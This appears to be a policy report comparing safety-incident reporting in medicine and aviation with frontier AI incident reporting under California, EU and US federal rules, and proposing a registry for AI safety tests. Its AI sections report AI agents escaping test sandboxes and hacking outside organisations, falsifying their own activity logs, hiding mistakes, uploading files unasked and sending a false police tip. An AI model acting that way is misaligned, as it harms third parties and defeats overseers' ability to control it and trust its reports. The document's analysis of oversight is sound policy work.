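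Outsiders usually can't calculate even the reporting ratio. Before using the FDA's new public dashboard, visitors must accept a warning that the data alone "cannot be used to establish event rates", track changes in those rates or compare products. The Association of Immunization Managers reproduces the warning.

### How much goes unreported

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had searched intensively for drug reactions and then checked how many had been reported. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported. For specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was still 85%.

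Multiplying the number of reports to correct for underreporting gives only a rough estimate, because the unreported share varies widely between studies. If 94% of reactions go unreported, each report represents about 17 reactions. But the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%, so one report could represent six reactions or 50. Reporting varies widely even for severe skin reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, a later review, cites a Canadian study in which only 4% of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, reached the national reporting programme. At one Australian centre, 71.6% of patients with severe skin reactions had a report.

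The variation also makes comparing products risky. *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System* (2020) estimates that VAERS, the US vaccine database, captured 13% of cases of anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction) after ordinary flu vaccine and 76% after the 2009 pandemic flu vaccine. If both vaccines had caused anaphylaxis at the same rate and been given to the same number of people, the pandemic vaccine would still have had almost six times as many reports of it.

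Publicity can change how likely people are to report side effects within weeks. In New Zealand, patients taking the antidepressant venlafaxine switched to a generic version. *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* found that reports averaged six a month before news coverage, about 26 after newspaper stories and 79 during four months of television items. "Nocebo" refers to people feeling worse because they expect to, so the coverage may have caused some symptoms as well as prompting people to report them.

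Official attention doesn't always have such a sudden effect. In *Does additional monitoring status increase the reporting of adverse drug reactions?*, Segec, Slattery and colleagues (2020) studied 11 medicines that European regulators had put on a list for closer monitoring and found that reports rose gradually.

### Comparing reports with other reports

An outsider who doesn't know how many people take MR-7 can still ask whether its reports are an unusual mix. This is called **disproportionality analysis**, and it starts from a table with two rows and two columns:

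| | Reports of liver failure | Reports of anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR-7 | a = 20 | b = 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | c = 200 | d = 98,800 | 99,000 |

Liver failure accounts for 2% of the reports about MR-7 and about 0.2% of the reports about other drugs. The **proportional reporting ratio** divides the first share by the second:

[a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)] = 0.02 ÷ 0.00202 ≈ 9.9

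The **reporting odds ratio** compares liver failure with everything else in each row:

(a / b) ÷ (c / d) = (20 × 98,800) ÷ (980 × 200) ≈ 10.1

The two ratios are close because liver failure makes up a small share of the reports in both rows. If MR-7 had the same mix of reports as other drugs, only about two of its 1,000 reports would concern liver failure.

Chance is an unlikely explanation for the other 18. *Infectious Complications and Toxicities of the Teclistamab Plus Daratumumab Combination* gives the standard formula for the odds ratio's 95% confidence interval, which here runs from about 6.3 to 16.0. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) gives a common rule for flagging a pair, which requires at least three reports and an interval entirely above one. MR-7 easily meets both conditions,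 so someone should look into it.

But MR-7 may not be the cause. Several people may have reported the same patient, or the drug may go mostly to patients whose livers were already at risk. Cutroneo and colleagues give the example of diabetes drugs and pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas, which diabetes itself makes more likely.

A ratio of 10 also doesn't mean that MR-7 multiplies the risk of liver failure by ten. The table would look the same whether 20,000 or 20 million people took the pill. The ratio also depends on unrelated complaints. Suppose a television programme prompts another 4,000 people to report nausea after taking MR-7. The pill now has 5,000 reports, and liver failure falls to 0.4% of them. The proportional reporting ratio drops to just under 2, below another common threshold, even though the danger to patients' livers hasn't changed. For reasons like these, Cutroneo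 and colleagues advise against using the ratios to compare the safety of different drugs.

Public data has made these ratios very easy to produce. *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* describes almost exponential growth since 2017 in published studies that use them, mostly by academics. In *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024) followed up 56 suspected new reactions, involving 24 drugs, that such studies had reported, and found no later study that confirmed any of them. One later study had looked for a link between antiviral drugs and miscarriage and found none. Some of the other suspected reactions may be real, but doctors have no way to know which.

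Outsiders also lack the information to judge whether a drug caused a reported harm. In 2024 the FDA's public dashboard for drugs left out the written accounts of what happened, which a doctor would need to make that judgment. Researchers may have to request them under the Freedom of Information Act.

### How the FDA follows up

FDA reviewers treat a high ratio as a reason to read the reports. They decide what counts as a case, remove duplicates and check when each reaction began. If a reaction fades when the patient stops taking the drug and returns when they resume it, that is strong evidence that the drug caused it. The reviewers also consult trials and published studies, and can look for the same pattern in Sentinel, a network of insurance claims and health records.

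The FDA tells the public about potential signals before it finishes investigating them. The 2007 Act that made companies post trial results also requires the agency to publish a list of new potential signals every quarter. The list, *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*, names each drug and the suspected risk. An entry means that the agency is investigating, not that it has concluded the drug is harmful. Each entry stays listed until the agency or the company acts, or the agency decides that no action is necessary. Possible actions include a new warning on the label, further studies and withdrawal from the market.

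One signal that proved correct involved the first US vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in babies. After the vaccine was licensed in 1998, VAERS received reports of intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and blocks it. *Enhancing vaccine safety surveillance* (2001) combined the reports with data from two other studies and estimated that the risk was about 23 times normal between three and seven days after vaccination. The vaccine left the market nine months after it was licensed, according to *Risk of Intussusception After Rotavirus Vaccination* (2017).

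Reports of suicidal thoughts and behaviour in people taking GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity, were misleading. The FDA began investigating the reports in July 2023. Six months later, the FDA (2024) said that they often contained too little information and that other factors could explain the events. It then pooled 91 trials with 107,910 patients and studied the records of 2.2 million people with diabetes. The FDA (2026) found no increased risk and asked the makers of three weight-loss drugs to remove a warning about suicide. The drugs had carried the warning since their approval because of concerns about older medicines.

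The rotavirus reports were easier to interpret because intussusception is rare and the cases came soon after vaccination. Suicidal thoughts are far more common and have many causes, so some of the millions of people on GLP-1 drugs would have had them anyway. Reports alone are a poor way to detect an increase in something already common.

### Misreading vaccine reports

Coincidence is an even bigger problem when a whole population gets a product at once. Suppose a million people receive a harmless vaccine, and 1% of people their age die in an ordinary year. About 190 of them will die in the week after the injection, and if doctors report every death, the public database will list them all as deaths after vaccination. During the COVID-19 pandemic, opponents of vaccination often presented such totals as deaths that the vaccines had caused.

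The same totals can also make a vaccine look safer than it is. By 10 January 2021, Americans had received 4,041,396 first doses of Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine, and VAERS had 1,266 reports of adverse events after them, equal to 0.03% of doses. The vaccine may have harmed fewer than 1,266 people, because a report doesn't show cause, or more, because many people don't report adverse events. Health officials picked out 108 of the reports to examine as possible severe allergic reactions.

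### Estimating missed events from two lists

Two incomplete lists can sometimes show how many events both of them missed. Suppose a hospital's incident reports list 30 pump failures, and its repair workshop separately lists 20. Twelve failures are on both lists. The workshop therefore recorded 12 of the 30 failures in the incident reports, or 40%. If it also recorded 40% of all failures, its 20 entries imply a total of 50:

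30 × 20 ÷ 12 = 50

The lists contain 38 different failures between them, so about 12 are on neither.

This calculation assumes that the lists are **independent**, meaning that being on one list doesn't change a failure's chance of being on the other. If nurses who file a report also send the pump for repair, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. If nurses think that either step is enough, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high. With only six shared failures, for example, the estimate would be 100.

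The assumption can fail even if neither list influences the other. Suppose there are 100 failures, 20 serious and 80 minor, and each list includes 80% of the serious ones and 10% of the minor ones. Each list will have about 24 entries, mostly the same serious failures, and the formula will give an estimated total of about 42.

The method also depends on matching entries correctly. If an analyst misses four of the 12 matches, the estimate rises from 50 to 75. For the rotavirus vaccine, researchers matched cases by birth date, sex, state, vaccination date and diagnosis date. They found 35 matches among 84 cases and estimated that VAERS had captured 47% of cases. De-identification removes many of these details, so outsiders often can't match cases themselves. Another problem is that many airlines forward reports from their own programmes to NASA, so the two sets are not independent.

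The share of cases that reach a database can decide whether a product looks safe. *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* describes 160 reports of intussusception that VAERS received after a newer rotavirus vaccine between February 2006 and September 2007. Assuming that VAERS captured 75% of cases, analysts found no increase above the normal rate over three weeks, and 0.91 times the expected number of cases in the first week. If VAERS had captured only 47%, as with the earlier vaccine, the first-week figure would have been about 1.45 times the expected number.

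Researchers also monitored the newer vaccine through a group of healthcare organisations whose records showed which children had received it and which later went to hospital, so they did not have to guess how many cases went unreported. Their early studies found no increased risk.

### What each system supports

| System | What outsiders can find out | What they can't |
|---|---|---|
| ClinicalTrials.gov | How many registered trials have no results, and how often adverse events occurred in each group of a trial | Whether every missing result is overdue, since some delays are lawful |
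| FDA adverse-event databases | Whether one type of event makes up an unusual share of a product's reports | How often the event happens, or which of two products is safer |
| NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System | That a hazard exists, and how it looked to the person who reported it | How common the hazard is, or whether it is growing |

Outsiders can get the most reliable counts from the trial registry, because it lists a trial even if the results never appear. Nobody registers an injury or a near miss in advance, so outsiders can't tell from the records when one goes unreported.

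Outsiders using NASA's reports also have to allow for the share that NASA publishes. The number of published reports about a hazard could rise because analysts chose to examine more of them. The FAA adds that some aviation workers don't know about the system and that different groups have different reasons to report. It advises against using the reports to determine trends but says they may be very effective for identifying hazards. For example, one pilot's report of a wrong altitude on a chart is enough for the chart's publisher to check it.

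A trend requires much more. FDA reviewers try to match reports and exposure by date, time period, the condition treated, the place of care and the reporting rules. For outsiders to do something similar, a release needs these fields:

| Field | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Dates of the event and of the report | A batch of late reports looks like a sudden rise in harm |
| Product and version | A fault in new software disappears into the average for all versions |
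| Type and severity of event | A rise in minor complaints hides a fall in deaths, or the reverse |
| Definition of a reportable event, with the date of each change | A broader definition looks like a more dangerous product |
| Type of reporter, and whether the law required the report | A new legal duty looks like more harm |
| A number for each event, and how many events the report covers | Duplicates inflate the count, and summaries shrink it |
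| Amount of use in the same period, place and group of users | Growing sales look like growing danger |
| Share of received reports that the agency published | A change in editing looks like a change in safety |
| Estimated share of events that people report, with the method | Publicity looks like danger |

The last field is the hardest to supply, because someone has to search for events that nobody reported. A regulator could do this every year in a sample of hospitals. Outsiders can follow a trend even when the share of events reported is low, as long as that share is stable or known. If people report 10% of liver reactions every year, and reports double while use of the drug stays the same, the reactions have probably doubled too.

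## Who sees frontier AI incident reports today

Outsiders have almost no data for calculating trends like these for frontier AI. In July 2025 only China and the European Union required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to Wei and Heim. California's law took effect in January 2026, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. But in California and the EU, companies send the reports to officials, who don't publish them. The public has learned about AI incidents mostly from the companies involved, victims and journalists.

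### The breach of Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced that an automated attacker had broken into its systems, and that it had detected and stopped the attack itself. A few days later OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, disclosed that the attackers were its own AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision. OpenAI had been testing how well they could hack. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, nobody had told the agents to leave the test or attack another company.

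OpenAI then let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. They reported in late August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. But OpenAI let them study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had handled the incident. The public therefore knows much more about what the agents did than about what OpenAI's managers knew.

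### Why California did not require a report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires frontier developers to tell the state about any **critical safety incident**. The term covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), or alters or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
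- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, for example through a cyberattack or help with a biological weapon.

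Developers report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. On 10 August its deputy director for homeland security, Jonathan Snow, told state legislators that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. Three of the four definitions of a reportable incident clearly don't fit, because the breach injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. If the agents had broken into a hospital's systems and a patient had died as a result, OpenAI would have had to report it.

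The deception category is harder to rule out. The law's exclusion covers only tests designed to bring out deception, and OpenAI was testing hacking, though KQED reports that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. The outside investigators later found that agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs. The state would still have had to judge that this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Snow testified about two weeks before the investigators published their findings, so he may not have known about the logs.

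A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every security breach involving an AI developer. It didn't cover similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta either. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models in training and evaluation (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*).

California may still learn more about the breach, because its attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation, according to Mission Local.

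### What happens to a report in California

Suppose an invented frontier developer, Ostrel, discovers on 1 March 2027 that it lost control of a model, which switched off a clinic's ventilation and injured two patients. Ostrel must report the incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, by 16 March. If the incident still poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, Ostrel must also warn an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

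The state's form must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain-language description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Ostrel can amend its report if it learns more. The law does not require the form to include how much people had used the model, so the state may be unable to work out how often such incidents happen. Members of the public can also file reports, but the office has to review only those from developers.

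A journalist can't get Ostrel's report, because SB 53 exempts it from the California Public Records Act. The office or the attorney general may send it to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity. If a medical device had injured the same two patients, anyone could have read about it in the FDA's database, including the manufacturer's name.

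From 1 January 2027, the office must instead give the public a yearly report with anonymised totals or summaries of the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. This could remove a lot, because there are so few frontier developers that even a vague description might identify one.

The first report may also have little to summarise. Fischer and Presta wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* (30 November 2026) that no AI "breakout" had clearly met California's definition. A total of zero could lead readers to wrongly conclude that 2026 was a quiet year.

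California receives some information that it doesn't have to publish even in summary. Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. Internal use matters because a company may use its most capable model for months before releasing it. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the records law doesn't apply to these summaries either.

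This secrecy makes it hard to check whether companies obey the law. Anyone can search ClinicalTrials.gov for a trial with missing results, but an outsider who hears nothing from California can't tell whether Ostrel had no incidents, reported some or hid them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". A violation can cost a company up to $1 million (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*), but the state can only penalize violations it learns about.

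California is still working out how to put the law into practice. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), one choice the state has to make is how to triage information about incidents.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 will shorten the deadline to 72 hours. Fischer and Presta note that both use essentially the same definition as California, so officials will hear sooner about the same rare events. On California's reading of that definition, OpenAI would not have had to report the Hugging Face breach in either state. One serious incident could also lead to reports in all three states. If each state publishes its own totals, readers who add them may count it three times.

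### What the EU was told

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, as one that leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of fundamental rights obligations. Under Article 55, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report these incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, and to national authorities where appropriate. They must also describe possible corrective measures, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes.

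"Undue delay" is vague, so a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines that run from when the company becomes aware of the incident:

| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

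These reports go to the authorities, not the public, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out. Article 78 of the Act also requires the authorities to protect the trade secrets and other confidential business information they obtain. A journalist could still ask the Commission for a report under the same EU rules that gave another drug company access to PTC Therapeutics' trial report, but the Commission might refuse in order to protect an open investigation.

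The Commission has given companies one protection that resembles the FDA's. According to act legal, the Commission says that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing.

OpenAI did notify the EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. Whether it had to is disputed. Fischer and Presta argue that the breach may fall outside the Act's definition of a serious incident, since it caused none of the listed harms. The Commission's non-binding guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report this breach, but warns that companies may not have to report future ones. Some lawyers also argue that the Act doesn't cover models in testing because it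 exempts research.

The AI Office gained enforcement powers on 2 August and sent its first formal requests for information to AI developers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had also hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the office's requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, but she didn't name the companies.

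This is a stronger response than California's reporting law produced, because the AI Office received a notification and could demand more. But the public has gained little from it so far. GovAI notes that the EU's rules don't require independent investigations of incidents or require developers to routinely share the lessons across the industry.

A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no official report on an incident known as "RubyGems", according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI. Euractiv adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

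In another case, OpenAI's agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts on a disused German-language wiki. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with Hugging Face. OpenAI had treated the episode as a research finding about its models' behaviour rather than a security incident. The Next Web found that the episode didn't fit neatly into any of the EU code's categories, so an unusual loss of control can go unreported if it does no measurable harm.

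### Federal requests and definitions

The United States has no federal law that generally requires AI developers to report dangerous behaviour by their models. Merken and Scarcella explain that other disclosure laws cover some cases. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material to investors, and every state requires companies to notify people when certain personal data leaks. But most known attacks by AI agents did not expose personal data, according to Fischer and Presta.

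The White House began to ask for more disclosure in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. Anthropic had told the model to fill in a practice form. The department processed none of the applications. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the White House's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately and quickly remedy any harm. At its first formal meeting, the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to design a way for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to the federal government.

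That demand doesn't have the force of a statute. Six weeks later, Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly required companies to report breakouts.

On 16 October three agencies published voluntary guidance. They were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The administration calls advanced AI "super intelligence", or SI, and NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines two kinds of event:

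- In a **control incident**, an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and these compromise the limits or controls that its operator had imposed. It counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.
- A **control near-miss** does not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

If an AI agent leaves its test environment but harms nobody, the event is a near miss by aviation's standard but a full incident under the federal guidance. Comparing near-miss counts from aviation and AI would therefore be misleading.

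The guidance also separates an agent that breaks its limits unprompted from one that a hostile outsider has tricked into misbehaving. If an outsider directed the action, it isn't primarily a control incident. The distinction helps engineers because the two problems need different fixes, but it would leave much of the harm from deliberate misuse out of a count of control incidents.

The table applies each definition to the same five events:

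| Event | California | EU | Federal guidance (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent tries to leave a test, and its controls stop it just in time | No report | Probably no report | Near miss |
| An agent leaves a test but affects nobody outside | Report only if it deceived its developer and showed a higher catastrophic risk | Probably no report | Control incident |
| An agent breaks into another company without injuring anyone | No report, according to state officials | Disputed | Control incident |
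| An agent escapes its developer's control and seriously injures a patient | Report | Report | Control incident |
| A criminal uses a model to plan one murder | No report | Probably report | Not a control incident |

The federal definition fits the Hugging Face breach best, but it is the only one of the three that no company has to follow.

The guidance ends by saying that a company should coordinate with the people affected by an incident, notify the government and share information publicly. Hoefer notes that the guidance creates channels for reporting incidents and near misses to NIST, the NSA and CISA. It also asks companies to score incidents by severity, although the agencies list severity scores among the areas for future work. Until the agencies settle on a common scale, companies may rate similar incidents differently. In November NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026)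 listed incident information sharing as another area for future work.

The public may not be able to read what companies volunteer, because Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act would probably protect at least part of a detailed account of a failed safeguard.

California could give federal guidance more force. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as SB 53's. A developer could then choose to follow the federal standard instead, but would break California law if it chose that standard and failed to meet it. The three agencies' guidance might qualify, but only if its voluntary steps were substantially equivalent to SB 53's fixed deadlines.

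### Delays before and after discovery

California's reporting deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, and the EU code's starts when the developer becomes aware of one, so a company that monitors its models poorly has more time to report. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Hoefer reports that Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of roughly two months, but a 15-day deadline starting at discovery would have shortened that delay little or not at all.

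It can also be unclear when a company has discovered an incident. OpenAI noticed irregular activity in May but did not connect its agents to the Hugging Face attack until July. A regulator would have to decide from which of those dates to count the reporting deadline. California's law requires the form to include the date of the incident but not the date of discovery. Researchers needed the discovery date when they measured late reporting to the FDA.

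Other delays happened after the company knew about the incident. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its AI agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then sent an e-mail to a general public inbox, according to Fischer and Presta. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory. Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment.

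### What companies volunteer

On 16 September 2026 OpenAI set its own deadlines, in OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Misalignment here means behaviour that departs from what a model's developers or users intended. Any employee can flag a suspected case. OpenAI's safety and alignment teams then review it, and it goes on one of three tracks, which Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe:

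| Track | When OpenAI says it will publish |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Within six business days |
| Minor investigation | Within 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Later, possibly after an initial notice |

The public gets these reports directly and knows which company they concern. That is more than California or the EU offers. The framework also covers odd behaviour that harms nobody. Employees who think OpenAI should disclose an incident can appeal to senior leadership if others overrule them.

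But the slowest track will generally apply to complex cases that involve other organisations, and security or legal obligations can delay publication further. The Hugging Face and Medicare breaches would probably both have been on that track. OpenAI has therefore allowed itself the most time to publish in the cases where outsiders most need a warning, though it could still warn the victims privately.

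OpenAI published six incidents with the framework. In some, models hid mistakes or uploaded files to the public internet without asking. Fried and Sabin date the earliest to October 2025, almost a year before the announcement. Kai Chen, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, told them that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no shared disclosure standard.

Voluntary disclosure also distorts comparisons between companies. In July, KQED found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed containment failures. Meta disclosed some later. A safety ranking based on published incidents might put OpenAI near the bottom partly because it had disclosed the most.

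Companies also exchange information privately. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May 2026 workshop, distinguishes this kind of continuous exchange from incident reporting, which means formally notifying a government body. Members can warn one another without waiting for anyone to decide whether an event meets a legal threshold. But they have no duty to publish what they learn, and a company outside the forum might not hear about a danger to its own systems. PSA Airlines had a similar problem near Reagan airport, where others held the radar data that would have shown it the risk.

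In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group associated with the chipmaker Nvidia, announced plans for a newer, broader proposal called the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, according to Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. SAFE would cover near misses as well as incidents, so that one company's close call could help others protect themselves. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reported that the Alliance had more than 120 members by then, though they had not necessarily promised to share their incidents. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software projects, presented SAFE as a request for comments, according to Antipov (2026), in *Linux Foundation представила SAFE*. SAFE was still a draft, and companies were not yet using it to exchange reports.

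## Registering AI safety tests and publishing their results

Frontier developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, and for unsafe behaviour, such as deceiving the people who run them. Like drug companies before the trial registry, they can see the results before deciding which tests to disclose.

### What developers publish now

Several leading developers publish a **model report**, sometimes called a model card or system card, with each new model. It describes tests they ran and gives the scores. A **risk report** makes a broader argument about whether the remaining dangers are acceptable. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's April 2026 policy commits the company to publishing risk reports with few redactions and giving outside reviewers a private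 version.

California has made some of this compulsory. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires every frontier developer to publish a **transparency report** no later than the day it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They can put all this in their ordinary model report.

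Large developers must also publish a framework describing how they set the thresholds at which they would consider a capability dangerous. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days.

A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing what it removed, and keep the full text for five years. Ostrel, the invented frontier developer, might black out the tasks in a hacking test and add a note that they would help attackers. Carmakers give their reasons for redacting crash narratives to NHTSA, not to readers. SB 53's list of permitted reasons leaves out ordinary confidential commercial information, so Ostrel doesn't seem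 to be allowed to redact a result merely because it would embarrass the company or drive away customers.

But the rule covers only what a developer has written and then removed. If Ostrel ran five hacking tests and summarised three, no redaction would show that two were missing. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and leaving out a bad result might count as one, but nobody could challenge the omission without knowing that the test existed.

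Ziosi explains that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence that can guide later policy. Short summaries produce rather little of it. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the law's approach "foundational but limited". The Governor of California announced in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) that the state was releasing next steps on mandatory safety standards, so California may go further.

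### What the reports leave out

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. The average score was 40, down from 58 a year earlier, partly because the index had new questions and new companies, including xAI, which scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic and Google each lost two to six points, while OpenAI lost 14 and Meta lost 29.

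The companies ran many tests, but they often described their methods too briefly for anyone to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model trained on the test questions may behave well on the test and badly elsewhere.

These scores date from just before SB 53 took effect, but later evidence is no more encouraging. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) covers about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. Of the combinations of model, test and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting that an outsider would need to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and test, only one party had published a score. Where several organisations had published the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold about half the time. These figures cover AI tests of all kinds,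 so they can't show whether safety tests are better or worse than the rest.

Even a fairly open developer leaves a lot out of its safety reporting. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published a technical report and a risk assessment, and outside bodies published their own evaluations. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that key sections of the risk assessment were redacted and that outsiders could not reproduce the safety findings.

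In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues found that the largest developers' recent model reports gave very little information about why the developers had chosen their tests, or whether they had run others and left them out. Turner and colleagues could count the missing antidepressant trials because the FDA had a list of all the trials. No such list exists for AI tests, so outsiders can't tell whether developers are hiding many bad results or none.

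### The parts of a registry

The table matches each part of ClinicalTrials.gov with a version for model tests. The six-month periods are only suggestions.

| Clinical trials | AI model tests | What SB 53 already requires |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors register the plan and outcomes within 21 days of the first enrolment | The developer registers the test, the threshold and the model version before the final run | A public framework on thresholds, but no list of planned tests |
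| Results are due a year after the last main measurement | Results are due on release, or six months after the final run if the developer hasn't released the model | A summary on or before release, and nothing public about unreleased models |
| Every sponsor fills in the same results tables | Every developer fills in the same table for each test | A summary in any format |
| Old versions of the entry stay public | The same | A justification for changes to the framework, but not for changes to a test |
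| A company can certify a delay of up to two years | A delay of up to six months for an unreleased model, if an outside body gets the results at once | No delay after release, but redactions are allowed |

SB 53 is stricter about timing than the clinical trial rules, because developers must publish the summary by the day the public can use the model. It is weakest at the start, when a developer decides what to test and what would count as a bad result.

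### One test from registration to publication

Suppose Ostrel is about to finish a model called Tern 3 and wants to know whether it could carry out cyberattacks alone. On 1 February 2027 it registers this test:

| Field | Ostrel's entry |
|---|---|
| **Question** | Can Tern 3 break into a simulated company network without human help? |
| **Model** | The version intended for release, with its safeguards switched off |
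| **Test** | 100 simulated networks, one attempt at each |
| **Threshold** | A success rate of 20% or more is dangerous |
| **Decision rule** | With 12 or fewer successes, Ostrel will conclude that Tern 3 is below the threshold. With 13 or more, it will treat Tern 3 as dangerous and add safeguards before release |
| **Comparison** | Ostrel's previous model, Tern 2 |
| **Withheld** | Descriptions of the networks, which an outside evaluator holds |

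The decision rule requires a score well below 20 because a dangerous model can score low by luck. If Tern 3's long-run success rate were 20%, it would still have about a 2.5% chance of scoring 12 or fewer in a single test.

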